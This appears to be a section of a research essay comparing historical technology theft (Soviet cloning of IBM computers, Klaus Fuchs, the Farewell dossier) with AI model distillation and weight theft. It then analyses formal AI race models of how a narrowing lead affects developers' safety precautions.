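Recent thefts appear to have helped the copier less. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known incidents against American companies, and China was the beneficiary in 80 percent of them. The victims' revenue fell by about 40 percent within five years, while companies that spies had targeted unsuccessfully suffered no such loss. Chinese exports in the affected sectors showed no net gain over ten years. Exports are a crude measure, since a company might use a stolen process to supply customers at home, and a 40 percent loss looks too large for a typical theft. Still, the result suggests that the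 victim's loss is a poor guide to the thief's gain.

### Cloning IBM's System/360

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers mostly could not run each other's programs, and the need for common standards grew as large enterprises began to automate, according to computer-museum.ru, a Russian site on the history of computing. Soviet planners decided to reproduce IBM's design, which would shorten development and let them use IBM's software. According to Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, a senior Soviet academician leaked this decision about five years before its official date of December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed an agreement with five East European allies.

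The clones, known as Ryad, began to reach customers in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the System/370, the 360's successor. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, a 1978 survey in an American computing journal, described Ryad as effectively a reverse-engineered System/360, backward by Western and Japanese standards but still of considerable importance. The bloc eventually built more than 15,000 of the machines.

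The case against cloning is that this delay repeats itself. A cloner cannot start until the original is on sale. By the time its factories are ready, the original's maker has moved on to a newer machine, and the cloner must either copy that one too or give up the compatibility that justified cloning. Meanwhile, its engineers get little practice designing computers from scratch. Sergei Lebedev, who designed the fastest Soviet computer of the 1960s, opposed the decision to clone for similar reasons.

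I think the argument that cloning kept the Soviet bloc behind is half right. Soviet factories were also years behind IBM in making electronic components, and a Soviet design would have had to use the same components. The American company Amdahl, founded by the System/360's chief architect, began selling IBM-compatible machines in 1975 that were faster than IBM's own. Amdahl had good chips and employed people who knew why IBM had made its choices. Cloning kept the Soviet bloc behind because the bloc had neither. Cloning also gave the bloc thousands of usable computers and a large library of software, which its planners may have valued more than being at the frontier.

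### Why weapons became harder to copy

In the early twentieth century, a determined country could copy the best weapons within a few years. Japan's navy relied mostly on British-made warships in 1905, but by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships larger and faster than their British counterparts. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that this is no longer possible because weapons have become much more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 has 5.6 million.

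Complex technology is harder to copy for two reasons. First, the copier needs laboratories, test sites, machine tools and skilled workers good enough to use what it has stolen, which Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity. In the Cold War the Soviet Union obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Second, much of the knowledge is tacit. Engineers often can't explain why they made a particular choice, and the choice may look irrational to anyone who wasn't there.

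"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" mainly compares Germany before the First World War, which quickly matched Britain's new battleships, with China, which struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite extensive hacking and access to foreign technology. Japan's F-2 fighter may be an even better example of how hard copying is. Japan had decades of American help in making weapons, yet the F-2 was no better than the F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

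In *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Gady (2019) interviewed the two brothers and asked about the most common objection, that a government with enough political will can copy anything. They answered that some skills take decades of practice regardless of will. China had spent more than $20 billion on jet engines in a decade, and its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

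The political scientist Robert Farley raised a second objection, pointing out that China trailed the United States in stealth technology but was ahead of everyone else. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli replied that stealth had spread remarkably slowly, given how long scientists had understood the physics. That is true but doesn't fully answer Farley, because a copier that comes second may still have gained a great deal, and the second-best technology may be good enough in a war near its own coast.

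Events since 2019 somewhat favor Farley. By 2025 China had built more J-20 stealth fighters than the United States ever built F-22s, and it was flying prototypes of newer designs. Gilli and Gilli were right that copying was slow, since the J-20 came well over a decade after the F-22, but they were less right about how long the American lead would remain comfortable. No one can say how much later the J-20 would have come without espionage, because there is no Chinese program that did without it to compare it with.

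### What distillation adds to an AI model

The clearest published measurement is in DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, because the company compared distillation with the alternative, reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek tried both methods on a version of Alibaba's Qwen about one-twentieth the size of R1, then tested the resulting models on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest.

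| Model | Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | Distillation from R1 | 72.6% |
| R1-Zero, 671 billion weights | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% |
| R1, 671 billion weights | Reinforcement learning plus selected examples | 79.8% |

Distillation added about 26 points to the small model's score, though the model still fell short of its teacher. The large model nearly matched the teacher through reinforcement learning alone. This single test was run by a company with an interest in showing that its best model needed no teacher, but it suggests that distillation helps most when the student is small or the developer is short of computing power.

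*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distills models, says that distilled data mostly gives a model its start and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning afterward. The start matters because reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts. If a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand tries, 16 tries give it a 1.6 percent chance of at least one success, so training usually has nothing to strengthen. If studying a teacher's answers raises the success rate to one in ten, the chance is 81 percent, and the model can then improve without the teacher.

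This is probably why distilled models sometimes catch up with their source. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained an Alibaba model on o1's answers reported that it outscored o1-preview, the version then available, on the AIME. They also warned that the teacher model limits how good a distilled model can get, and that distillation may tempt researchers to neglect original work, which is close to what happened in East Germany.

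The White House said in its April 2026 memorandum that models distilled without permission do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently. The example given was the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, a model from Z.AI, one of the companies the American agencies accuse. Both could be right, since a distilled model can beat the original at one skill and do worse at most others. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* similarly describes the gains from distillation as very large for some skills, particularly where a developer has not yet built its own training process, and small for others.

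*Keeping Up with the GPTs*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that copying rivals' methods or training on their models' output (distillation) mainly helps a developer catch up, and that only better algorithms and data of its own give it a chance of taking the lead. The essay adds that copying closes a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, a condition politicians tend to overlook. American companies routinely distill their own models too.

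### The gap in months

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14, in data through late 2025. A later Epoch AI comparison found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That is not quite the same comparison, but most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the German broadcaster DW (2026) reported in the summer that China was only a few months behind.

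Stanford's 2026 AI Index measures the gap in performance rather than time and puts the top American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). This is consistent with Epoch's figures, because a small difference in scores can take months to close.

Estimates of China's lag also depend on how one counts the months. Suppose American models score 150 in January and 156 in May, and a Chinese model scores 153 in August. China is three months behind if one counts from the May model and seven if one counts from the January model. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and measure the distance between the lines. Two estimates that differ by two or three months may therefore differ only because of the counting method.

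None of these figures shows how much distillation contributes. The agencies trace the alleged campaigns to late 2024, and in the two years before that Chinese models were never more than 14 months behind on Epoch's index. Distillation may well have shortened the gap since then, but more chips, cheaper training methods and published research could have done so too. A better test would be whether the gap widens after American companies shut down false accounts or hide more of their models' reasoning.

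### Tacit knowledge and stolen weights

Copying an AI model takes less tacit knowledge than copying a jet engine. An engine maker may need years to find out why a turbine blade fails, whereas a developer can test a newly trained model within hours and try again. A few wrong answers in the training data do little harm, but a small flaw in a blade can destroy an engine. The original model's answers also contain some of its developer's skill in a form that another model can learn from, unlike a drawing of a propeller.

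Training a frontier model from scratch, by contrast, takes experience in choosing data, keeping thousands of chips working together, and noticing early that a run has gone wrong. Chinese developers already have much of this experience, so the comparison with jet engines does not fit them. They resemble the East German industries that were close to the frontier and gained most from spying. But they are short of advanced chips, so their position is more like that of Kurchatov, who had a good design but not enough uranium.

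Stealing a model's weights would give a copier more than distillation can. The copier would get all of the model's skills, including those a distiller wouldn't think to ask about. It could read the model's hidden reasoning and the exact probabilities for every next word, which would let it distill the model far more thoroughly into smaller ones. It could also continue the model's training and remove its safeguards, and no American company could cut off its access. It would still need enough chips to run the model.

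The gap in months roughly limits how much stealing a model's weights can help. If Chinese developers would match today's best public model in four to seven months anyway, stealing its weights saves them about that much time and lets them build on the model in the meantime. Stealing an unreleased model could help more, and outsiders cannot distill one because it has no public interface to query.

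## How did governments respond to discovered theft, and did the race speed up?

The discovery in 1950 that Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviet Union led the United States to speed up a hydrogen bomb project that the first Soviet atomic test had already prompted. In 1981 a set of KGB documents, the Farewell dossier, showed how much Western technology Soviet spies were collecting. The United States and its allies mostly responded by expelling spies, tightening controls and trying to sabotage the technology the spies took home. The responses differed largely because the spying exposed in 1981, unlike Fuchs's, was still going on and could be disrupted.

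### The hydrogen bomb decision

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb gets most of its energy from fusing light ones. In 1949 nobody had a working design. American physicists called the idea the Super and expected it to be about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Fuchs confessed four days before President Truman announced that the United States would pursue it, but the timing alone does not show that the confession caused the decision.

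| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 29, 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| October 30, 1949 | The government's scientific advisers recommend against the hydrogen bomb |
| January 27, 1950 | Fuchs signs a confession in London |
| January 31, 1950 | Truman announces that work on the hydrogen bomb will continue |
| February 1, 1950 | Truman learns about Fuchs |
| March 10, 1950 | Truman secretly orders preparations for producing the bomb |
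| June 25, 1950 | The Korean War begins |

The Soviet test immediately prompted the director of Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, to propose a six-day week and a larger staff, the weapons physicist Herbert York recounts in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, met at the end of October. Its members wanted more atomic bombs but opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, and most of them thought its danger to humanity outweighed its military value. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed that nations pledge not to develop it. They thought that other countries could detect any test that broke the pledge, and that atomic bombs would be enough of a deterrent in the meantime.

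The military disagreed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote on November 23 that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one "would be intolerable." Two days later Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, urged Truman to give the weapon the highest priority. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) put the odds that the weapon was feasible at better than even and argued from the Soviets' recent accomplishments that they could build one too. The commissioners also warned the president, in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that a congressional committee was preparing to take up the question itself.

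None of these arguments depended on a spy. By late January, the chairman, David Lilienthal, was the only commissioner still firmly siding with the advisers, and on January 31 he reluctantly joined the recommendation to go ahead. Truman approved it in a seven-minute meeting. He learned about Fuchs the next day, according to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989), the most detailed study of the decision. York later wrote that three senior officials already knew about him, but Galison and Bernstein found no contemporary evidence for this and a good deal against it. They think the decision was virtually inevitable by then anyway.

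### What the confession changed

Truman had agreed to a hydrogen bomb program that would go at least as far as a test, at an estimated cost of $100 million to $200 million, but had left its pace open. He had also ordered a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet atomic bomb, which became the National Security Council policy paper *NSC 68*. Fuchs's confession bore on how fast the program should go. The Atomic Energy Commission left the hydrogen bomb out of its February 3 statement about Fuchs, but newspapers made the connection at once, and some announced that he had given the weapon away. The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee said Fuchs would save the Soviets "perhaps a year or more."

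Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs had helped the Soviets much with the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Fuchs had attended a secret conference on it at Los Alamos in April 1946, but there had been almost nothing useful to learn there. Oppenheimer told officials on February 27, 1950, that if the Soviets had made any progress with what Fuchs told them, they were "marvelous indeed."

Eleven days later Truman ordered preparations for production, before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. Galison and Bernstein give two main reasons, fear of what Fuchs had passed on and a bleak new military assessment of what atomic bombing could achieve against the Soviet Union. Another historian, David Rosenberg, considers such assessments central to Truman's thinking, which would suggest that Fuchs's confession mattered less to the decision. The Korean War would probably have led to a similar order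 by the summer, in which case Fuchs's exposure sped up the program by a few months.

Fuchs's confession brought few physicists to the hydrogen bomb project. Strauss planned to show parts of it to Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, to "straighten Bethe out." Bethe had already told Bradbury that the weapon was morally wrong and that only a war might change his mind, and he agreed to consult after the fighting began in Korea. Public support for building the bomb first did not grow either. At the end of January, Americans were split 48 percent to 45 over whether to build it before seeking an agreement with Moscow. In March, 68 percent wanted to seek international control first, though most expected the attempt to fail.

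Secrecy even got in the way of recruiting. In March the Atomic Energy Commission forbade its staff and consultants to discuss the technical side of hydrogen weapons, including unclassified information. Two weeks later Bradbury, who was short of theorists, complained that the best way to recruit scientists would be to tell them how things really stood. He thought this would probably tell "Uncle Joe" Stalin very little.

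### What Fuchs had given away

*The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) uses a secret history that Bethe wrote in 1952 to explain why the hydrogen bomb design that Fuchs passed on did not work. That design, the Super of 1946, was a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which an atomic bomb was supposed to ignite at one end. Igniting it required tritium, a still heavier form that exists in nature only in traces. For each kilogram of tritium it made, a reactor could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Soon after Truman's decision, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant found that the Super needed far more tritium than its chief advocate, Edward Teller, had assumed. Ulam and Fermi then calculated that, even if the fuel ignited, heat would probably escape faster than the reactions could replace it.

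Bethe wrote that by the end of 1950, theoretical work had shown that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong." Hirsch and Mathews therefore call the hydrogen bomb secrets that Fuchs knew "worse than worthless." In early 1951, almost five years after Fuchs left Los Alamos, Ulam and Teller devised the design that worked, which used the energy of an atomic bomb to squeeze the fuel before burning it.

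So Washington sped up partly because it feared the Soviets had the same plan it was following, a plan that could not work. Bethe believed that physicists could have done the decisive calculations before Truman committed the country. But the rush did get those calculations done, and in a 1951 test designed for another purpose, radiation happened to carry the energy, a method Teller then adapted for the working design.

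Hirsch and Mathews also make a more speculative claim, that the Soviets learned the secret from the fallout of the first American hydrogen explosion, on November 1, 1952. Extreme compression leaves unusual heavy atoms in the debris, and British scientists told Bethe that they had worked out the principle from Soviet fallout this way. Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, had worried that the test would help the Soviets. Bethe thought the three years between that test and the Soviet test of 1955 were about as long as a copy would take, but admitted that he couldn't prove the Soviets had learned the secret from the fallout.

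The New York Times' *Spy's Role in Soviet H-Bomb Now Discounted* (1990) reports Hirsch saying that Andrei Sakharov, who would have known, denied that Soviet scientists learned about the H-bomb from American fallout. Sakharov's memoirs describe collecting fresh snow after the American test, but a chemist poured the concentrated sample down the drain. The fallout theory now looks doubtful for the Soviet Union, even if it holds for Britain.

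The Soviet hydrogen bomb program had been under way since 1948, before the confession, and Igor Kurchatov's deputy dated a "new attack" on the problem to a few months after the 1949 test. *Early steps in the Cold War*, a local history from the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, says that Moscow demanded a progress report from its scientists four days after Truman's order of March 10, and concludes that the race was on. But the order was secret, so if Soviet officials were reacting to an American decision, it was more likely the public one of January 31. By then the same faulty papers had alarmed both governments, first by showing Moscow that Americans were working on a hydrogen bomb and later by showing Washington that Moscow knew.

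### The argument that theft made the world safer

Some of the people who passed atomic secrets to Moscow said they were trying to prevent a war. A 1994 report by the Federation of American Scientists collects several of their explanations. David Greenglass, a technician at Los Alamos, testified that he thought two great powers with the bomb would offset each other and that this might be the best way to peace. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who worked on the project in Canada, called his spying a contribution to the safety of mankind. An American physicist code-named Perseus supposedly feared that the Pentagon would destroy socialism while only the United States had the bomb, but that story comes from the KGB, and Perseus may never have existed. Fuchs, by contrast, confessed that he had started with complete confidence in Soviet policy, so he seems to have wanted the Soviet Union to have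 the bomb more than he wanted a balance.

The argument doesn't depend on the spies' sincerity. A country with the only bomb can threaten or attack without fear of retaliation, and has a reason to act before its monopoly ends. Once both sides can retaliate, neither gains by striking, so anything that brings that point closer makes war less likely. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project and had no sympathy for spies, wrote in 1961 that the threat of one-sided atomic war would last until each great power had a full arsenal.

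The fear of an American attack had some basis. In late 1949 Lilienthal summed up the views of the chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee as "blow them off the face of the earth, quick." In February 1950 *Newsweek* reported that some members of Congress had begun to speculate about a preventive war (reprinted in the Otago Daily Times' *Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950).

Both of those remarks about attacking came after the Soviet test. A preventive attack looks most urgent to those inclined to launch one when a rival has its first few bombs but cannot yet retaliate on a large scale. Theft brought that period forward by a year or two without clearly making it shorter. This is a better reply to the fear of an American attack than the usual one, which is that the United States had four years in which to attack and did not. Robert Serber, another Los Alamos physicist, told FAS that people with these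 fears "did not understand America," but the spies couldn't have known that the United States would not attack.

The Soviet test pushed the United States toward developing a much larger weapon, and Fuchs's exposure sped this up a little. Groves was writing about full arsenals, which spies could not deliver and the Soviet Union took many more years to build. Mutual deterrence may well have kept the peace after that, though the former CIA director William Colby called it a "miracle" that the world got through those decades without a nuclear war. There is therefore a stronger case for parity than for stealing to reach it.

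### The Farewell dossier

Moscow used the détente of the 1970s, a period of easier relations with the West, to collect technology. In 1970 the KGB set up Directorate T for this purpose, and its officers abroad, known as Line X, joined Soviet trade and science delegations. About a third of one 100-member agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers, and a visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Gus Weiss, an economist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, reports these details in *The Farewell Dossier*, an article published by the CIA. He had suspected a Soviet master plan for years, but officials kept telling him there was no evidence.

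The evidence came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated what Directorate T collected. He gave 4,000 KGB documents to French intelligence, which called him Farewell, and President Mitterrand told Reagan about him in July 1981. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and gave more than 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. The KGB had obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what it was asked for, especially in radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors.

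Washington did not announce its response. The CIA set up a center to track the loss of technology, and the Pentagon looked for ways to tighten controls. The CIA's deputy director went to Europe to brief NATO governments, which expelled or compromised about 200 Soviet officers and sources. By Weiss's account, Line X collapsed in Europe and Soviet technology collection never recovered. In January 1983 Reagan signed a directive on relations with the Soviet Union that stressed control of technology, and Weiss credits Vetrov's reports for that emphasis.

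Vetrov had supplied a list of what the KGB still wanted, and in January 1982 Weiss proposed to CIA director William Casey that the United States supply these items in versions that would look genuine but fail later. Weiss reasoned that even if a double agent gave the plan away, the Soviets would start to distrust everything Line X had collected, including the good items. Casey and Reagan liked the plan, and American companies helped prepare the goods. Weiss reports that doctored chips went into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines into a gas pipeline, and defective plans into chemical plants and a tractor factory, and that the Pentagon planted misleading information about stealth aircraft.

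Outside sources have confirmed little of this. Weiss was describing a program that he had proposed himself, and he offers no Soviet evidence of the damage. He also does not discuss how the two measures conflicted. The doctored goods depended on a working spy network for delivery, and the expulsions were shutting that network down. Allied governments could get the full benefit of both only by sending the goods before expelling the spies.

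The best-known part of the story, an explosion in Siberia, is the least certain. In a February 2004 column carried by the Taipei Times (2004), William Safire, a columnist who had worked down the hall from Weiss in the Nixon administration, wrote that the CIA's sabotage had caused a huge explosion there. A memoir by Thomas Reed, a former Reagan official, tells a similar story, in which American satellites detected a gas pipeline blowing up. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), from the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, reported that its staff had found no primary source or US government document for the explosion and relied largely on Reed's recollections. Weiss's article mentions flawed turbines on a pipeline but no explosion. The event remains disputed and is not a proven success of sabotage.

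The dossier does not seem to have started a new race. Reagan had taken office intent on closing what he saw as a Soviet lead in strategic weapons, and Weiss dates the collapse of Line X to the beginning of the defense buildup. The documents made Weiss's colleagues angrier about the theft, but they also showed that much of Soviet military research depended on Western research, which was a reason to cut off the supply.

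### Spoiled goods and spoiled answers

The advice that American AI companies subtly alter their replies to suspected copiers loosely resembles Weiss's plan. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the aim is to "attenuate the payoffs" for the copier. As in 1982, the victim lets the copying continue but makes the copied material less valuable. The copier then has to doubt every answer it receives, including the good ones.

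The comparison fails because a Soviet factory might discover a bad turbine only after installing it, while an AI developer can run a piece of code or check a sum in seconds. Suppose a provider spoils one answer in five and the copier's tests catch nine out of ten spoiled answers. Of every 100 answers, the copier keeps 82, about two of them bad. Each good answer then costs a quarter more, which won't stop a company with a large budget. Spoiling works better on answers that no program can check, such as legal advice or a long chain of reasoning, but the copier may compare those with answers from another American company's model.

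Identifying the target is harder too. Weiss had the KGB's own shopping list, while an AI company has to guess from patterns of use. It will sometimes guess wrong, and an honest customer with an unusual workload would then unknowingly pay for deliberately worse answers. The agencies have also published their advice, whereas the Farewell plan was secret. Weiss thought exposure would only make the Soviets distrust what they had stolen, but distrust does less damage when stolen material is easy to check.

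The aims also differ. Weiss wanted Soviet equipment to fail, while the agencies ask only that copying be made less worthwhile. A company that went as far as Weiss would put hidden errors into a model that might later advise patients or write software for a power plant. Several of the accused companies publish their model weights, so some of the people relying on the faulty models would be Americans.

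### When discovery speeds up a race

Two cases can't establish a rule, but the differences between them plausibly explain the responses. By 1950 the important loss was over. Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946, the Soviet Union had tested its bomb, and no expulsion or embargo could take the design back. Neither side had the next weapon, and American officials believed that coming second could be disastrous, so going faster was the obvious option left. In 1981 the theft was still going on, the dossier named the people doing it, and the United States was ahead in most of what they were taking, so cutting off their access looked more useful than another crash program.

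Discovering a past theft isn't enough by itself to speed up a race. The 1999 allegation that China had taken American warhead designs also concerned old losses, but no American crash program followed, presumably because China's arsenal was still far smaller than America's and there was no new weapon to race for.

Officials' knowledge of what had been stolen also affected their response. Vetrov's documents recorded what the KGB had obtained and what it still lacked. In 1950 officials mostly assumed the worst about what Fuchs had passed on, although Oppenheimer had given them a better estimate before the March order. Publicity probably added pressure in 1950, but it can't fully explain the decision to speed up, because Truman kept that decision secret.

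The distillation dispute looks more like the 1981 case, because the alleged copying is still going on and American companies can see some of the accounts involved. Washington has so far responded mainly with warnings, advice on detection and proposed sanctions. The theft of an unreleased model's weights would look more like the 1950 case, particularly if each government thought the next model would be decisive. Nobody could take back the stolen file, and calls to go faster would probably start before anyone had worked out what the thief could do with it. In 1950, Truman's advisers had a correct estimate of what the thief could do by February 27.

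## What happens to safety when copying narrows a lead?

In the best-known formal model of an AI race, a leader that loses half its lead to a copier takes fewer precautions, because it can no longer take as many and still finish first. If the rivals are very hostile, the chance of disaster in this model can rise from 40 to 70 percent. In some later models, a copier that catches up becomes more careful, and in others both sides slow down together. Copying might also slow the leader by making research less profitable, or calm both governments by showing each how far the other has got, but there is little evidence for either effect.

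### How the race model works

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first. Whether its AI works or causes a disaster is then a matter of chance.

| Symbol | Meaning |
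|---|---|
| n | Number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ |
| µ | The highest capability a team can have; the larger it is, the less a team gains by cutting corners |
| s | A team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety); also the probability that its AI works if it wins |
| e | Enmity, from 0 to 1: how much a team minds a rival's success |
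| Δ | The lead: the top team's capability minus the second team's |

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e. It doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, since it has to make up the whole lead by cutting corners. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the follower. Conceding is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e. Overtaking is the better choice when

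s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore be as careful as Δ/e without provoking the follower, and if it were any more careful it would lose the race. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e),

and the chance of disaster is 1 − s. In this two-team case only the follower's enmity matters. The leader wins anyway, so its own feelings about the follower don't affect its choice.

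### Halving the lead

Suppose the leader starts 0.6 ahead and copying cuts the lead to 0.3.

| Follower's enmity | Chance of disaster, lead 0.6 | Chance of disaster, lead 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, the lead is 0.3. If the leader kept its safety at 0.8, the follower would overtake at a safety level of 0.5, because that is worth 0.5 to the follower and conceding is worth only 0.4. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.6, where the two options are worth the same to the follower. In the last row, copying doesn't reduce safety because the remaining lead is still larger than the follower's enmity.

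The lead is measured on the same scale as safety, so converting it to months requires knowing how much time precautions take. If dropping every precaution would save a developer ten months, a lead of 0.6 is six months, which is within the range of recent estimates of China's lag. If dropping them would save only two months, a six-month lead is 3 on this scale, and halving it wouldn't affect safety. The size of the effect therefore depends on how much time developers spend on safety, which outsiders don't know well.

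### Knowing how far the rival has got

Spying narrows the lead, but it also tells the spy's employer how far ahead the rival is, and that knowledge changes the race by itself. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Know nothing | Know only their own | Know both |
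|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are known, two strong teams that are close in capability will also cut corners, which makes full knowledge the most dangerous case in the first row. In the second row, where enmity is lower and cutting corners brings a larger gain, full knowledge is safer than each team knowing only its own capability. Both rows are safest when teams know neither capability, but a company can hardly choose not to know its own.

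In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k₁ and k₂ are two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and over 99 percent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety again becomes Δ/e. In an example with high enmity, knowing the rival's capability lowers the risk if m is below about 6 and raises it above that. When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners gains little even in a close race, and a state that learns it is far behind may stop trying.

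The three researchers expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, as most new AI models do. But no AI release so far has ended the race, so it's hard to say which side of the threshold AI is on.

Their main example of ignorance raising the risk is the missile race of the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 Americans learned that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles and the United States had 40. But the United States kept building after learning this and had more than 1,000 by 1965, which weakens the example. Their example of the opposite effect, in which knowledge raises the risk, is Sputnik. The 1957 launch showed Washington that the Soviet Union was close, and the American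 satellite program rushed into a test that failed that December.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe change a different assumption in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, states choose when to deploy a risky technology, and the follower may deploy it before either side understands it well. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower waits until it has caught up, so closing the gap adds risk. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, it deploys early while it is behind because it expects to lose if it waits. Catching up then lowers the risk to both, because the follower can win without gambling.

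This is the best theoretical case that theft could make a race safer, but it holds only if the copier catches up. The outcome could be worst if copying turns a hopeless follower into a capable one that is still behind. Distillation might do that, because it usually gives the copier some but not all of the original's abilities.

Catching up also helps in a newer model, in which firms can change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that safety research advances steadily and that the danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If the danger is great enough, the leader may pause until its rival catches up, after which both advance only as fast as safety research. If the danger is small, both race. At levels in between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one example, a leader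 that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing, but that is enough to make it race.

### Whether expected copying slows the leader

Companies develop new models partly because they expect to make money before competitors match them. If a model costs $1 billion to develop and brings in an extra $200 million for every month it stays ahead, an eight-month lead earns $1.6 billion. A four-month lead earns only $800 million, which is less than the model cost. A company that expects copiers to halve its lead should therefore build a cheaper model or none. That would slow progress at the frontier and give safety research more time.

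None of the race models above includes this effect. Armstrong and colleagues fix each team's capability in advance, Emery-Xu and colleagues fix the budgets, and development costs nothing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The evidence from past thefts is indirect. Kao and Tadepalli found that American companies lost a large share of their revenue after spies stole from them, but lower revenue doesn't always mean less research.

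There are good reasons to doubt that copying would slow the leader much. A shorter lead is a reason to hurry, because a company whose models earn extra money for only four months may want a new one every four months. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that when a firm's rival is more advanced, the firm's next advance raises its profits by at least as large a percentage. Under that assumption, the last firm still developing goes at least as far as a monopolist would. The paper does not test the assumption, but it is plausible where customers quickly switch to the best model. Governments can also pay for research that companies no longer find profitable, and the United States sped up its nuclear weapons program after Fuchs's confession in 1950.

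Even if copying slows the leader, it may not make the race safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the danger depends on how far the frontier is ahead of safety research, so a slower leader helps. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the danger grows as the lead shrinks, and a leader that invests less loses its lead sooner. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether the main danger comes from the speed of progress or from companies cutting corners to finish first.

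### Spying as reassurance

Albert Einstein, quoted in *Newsweek* in 1947, said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. A well-placed spy in Germany might have told him so. But good news about a rival doesn't necessarily stop a program already under way. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, who noted that the bomb project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

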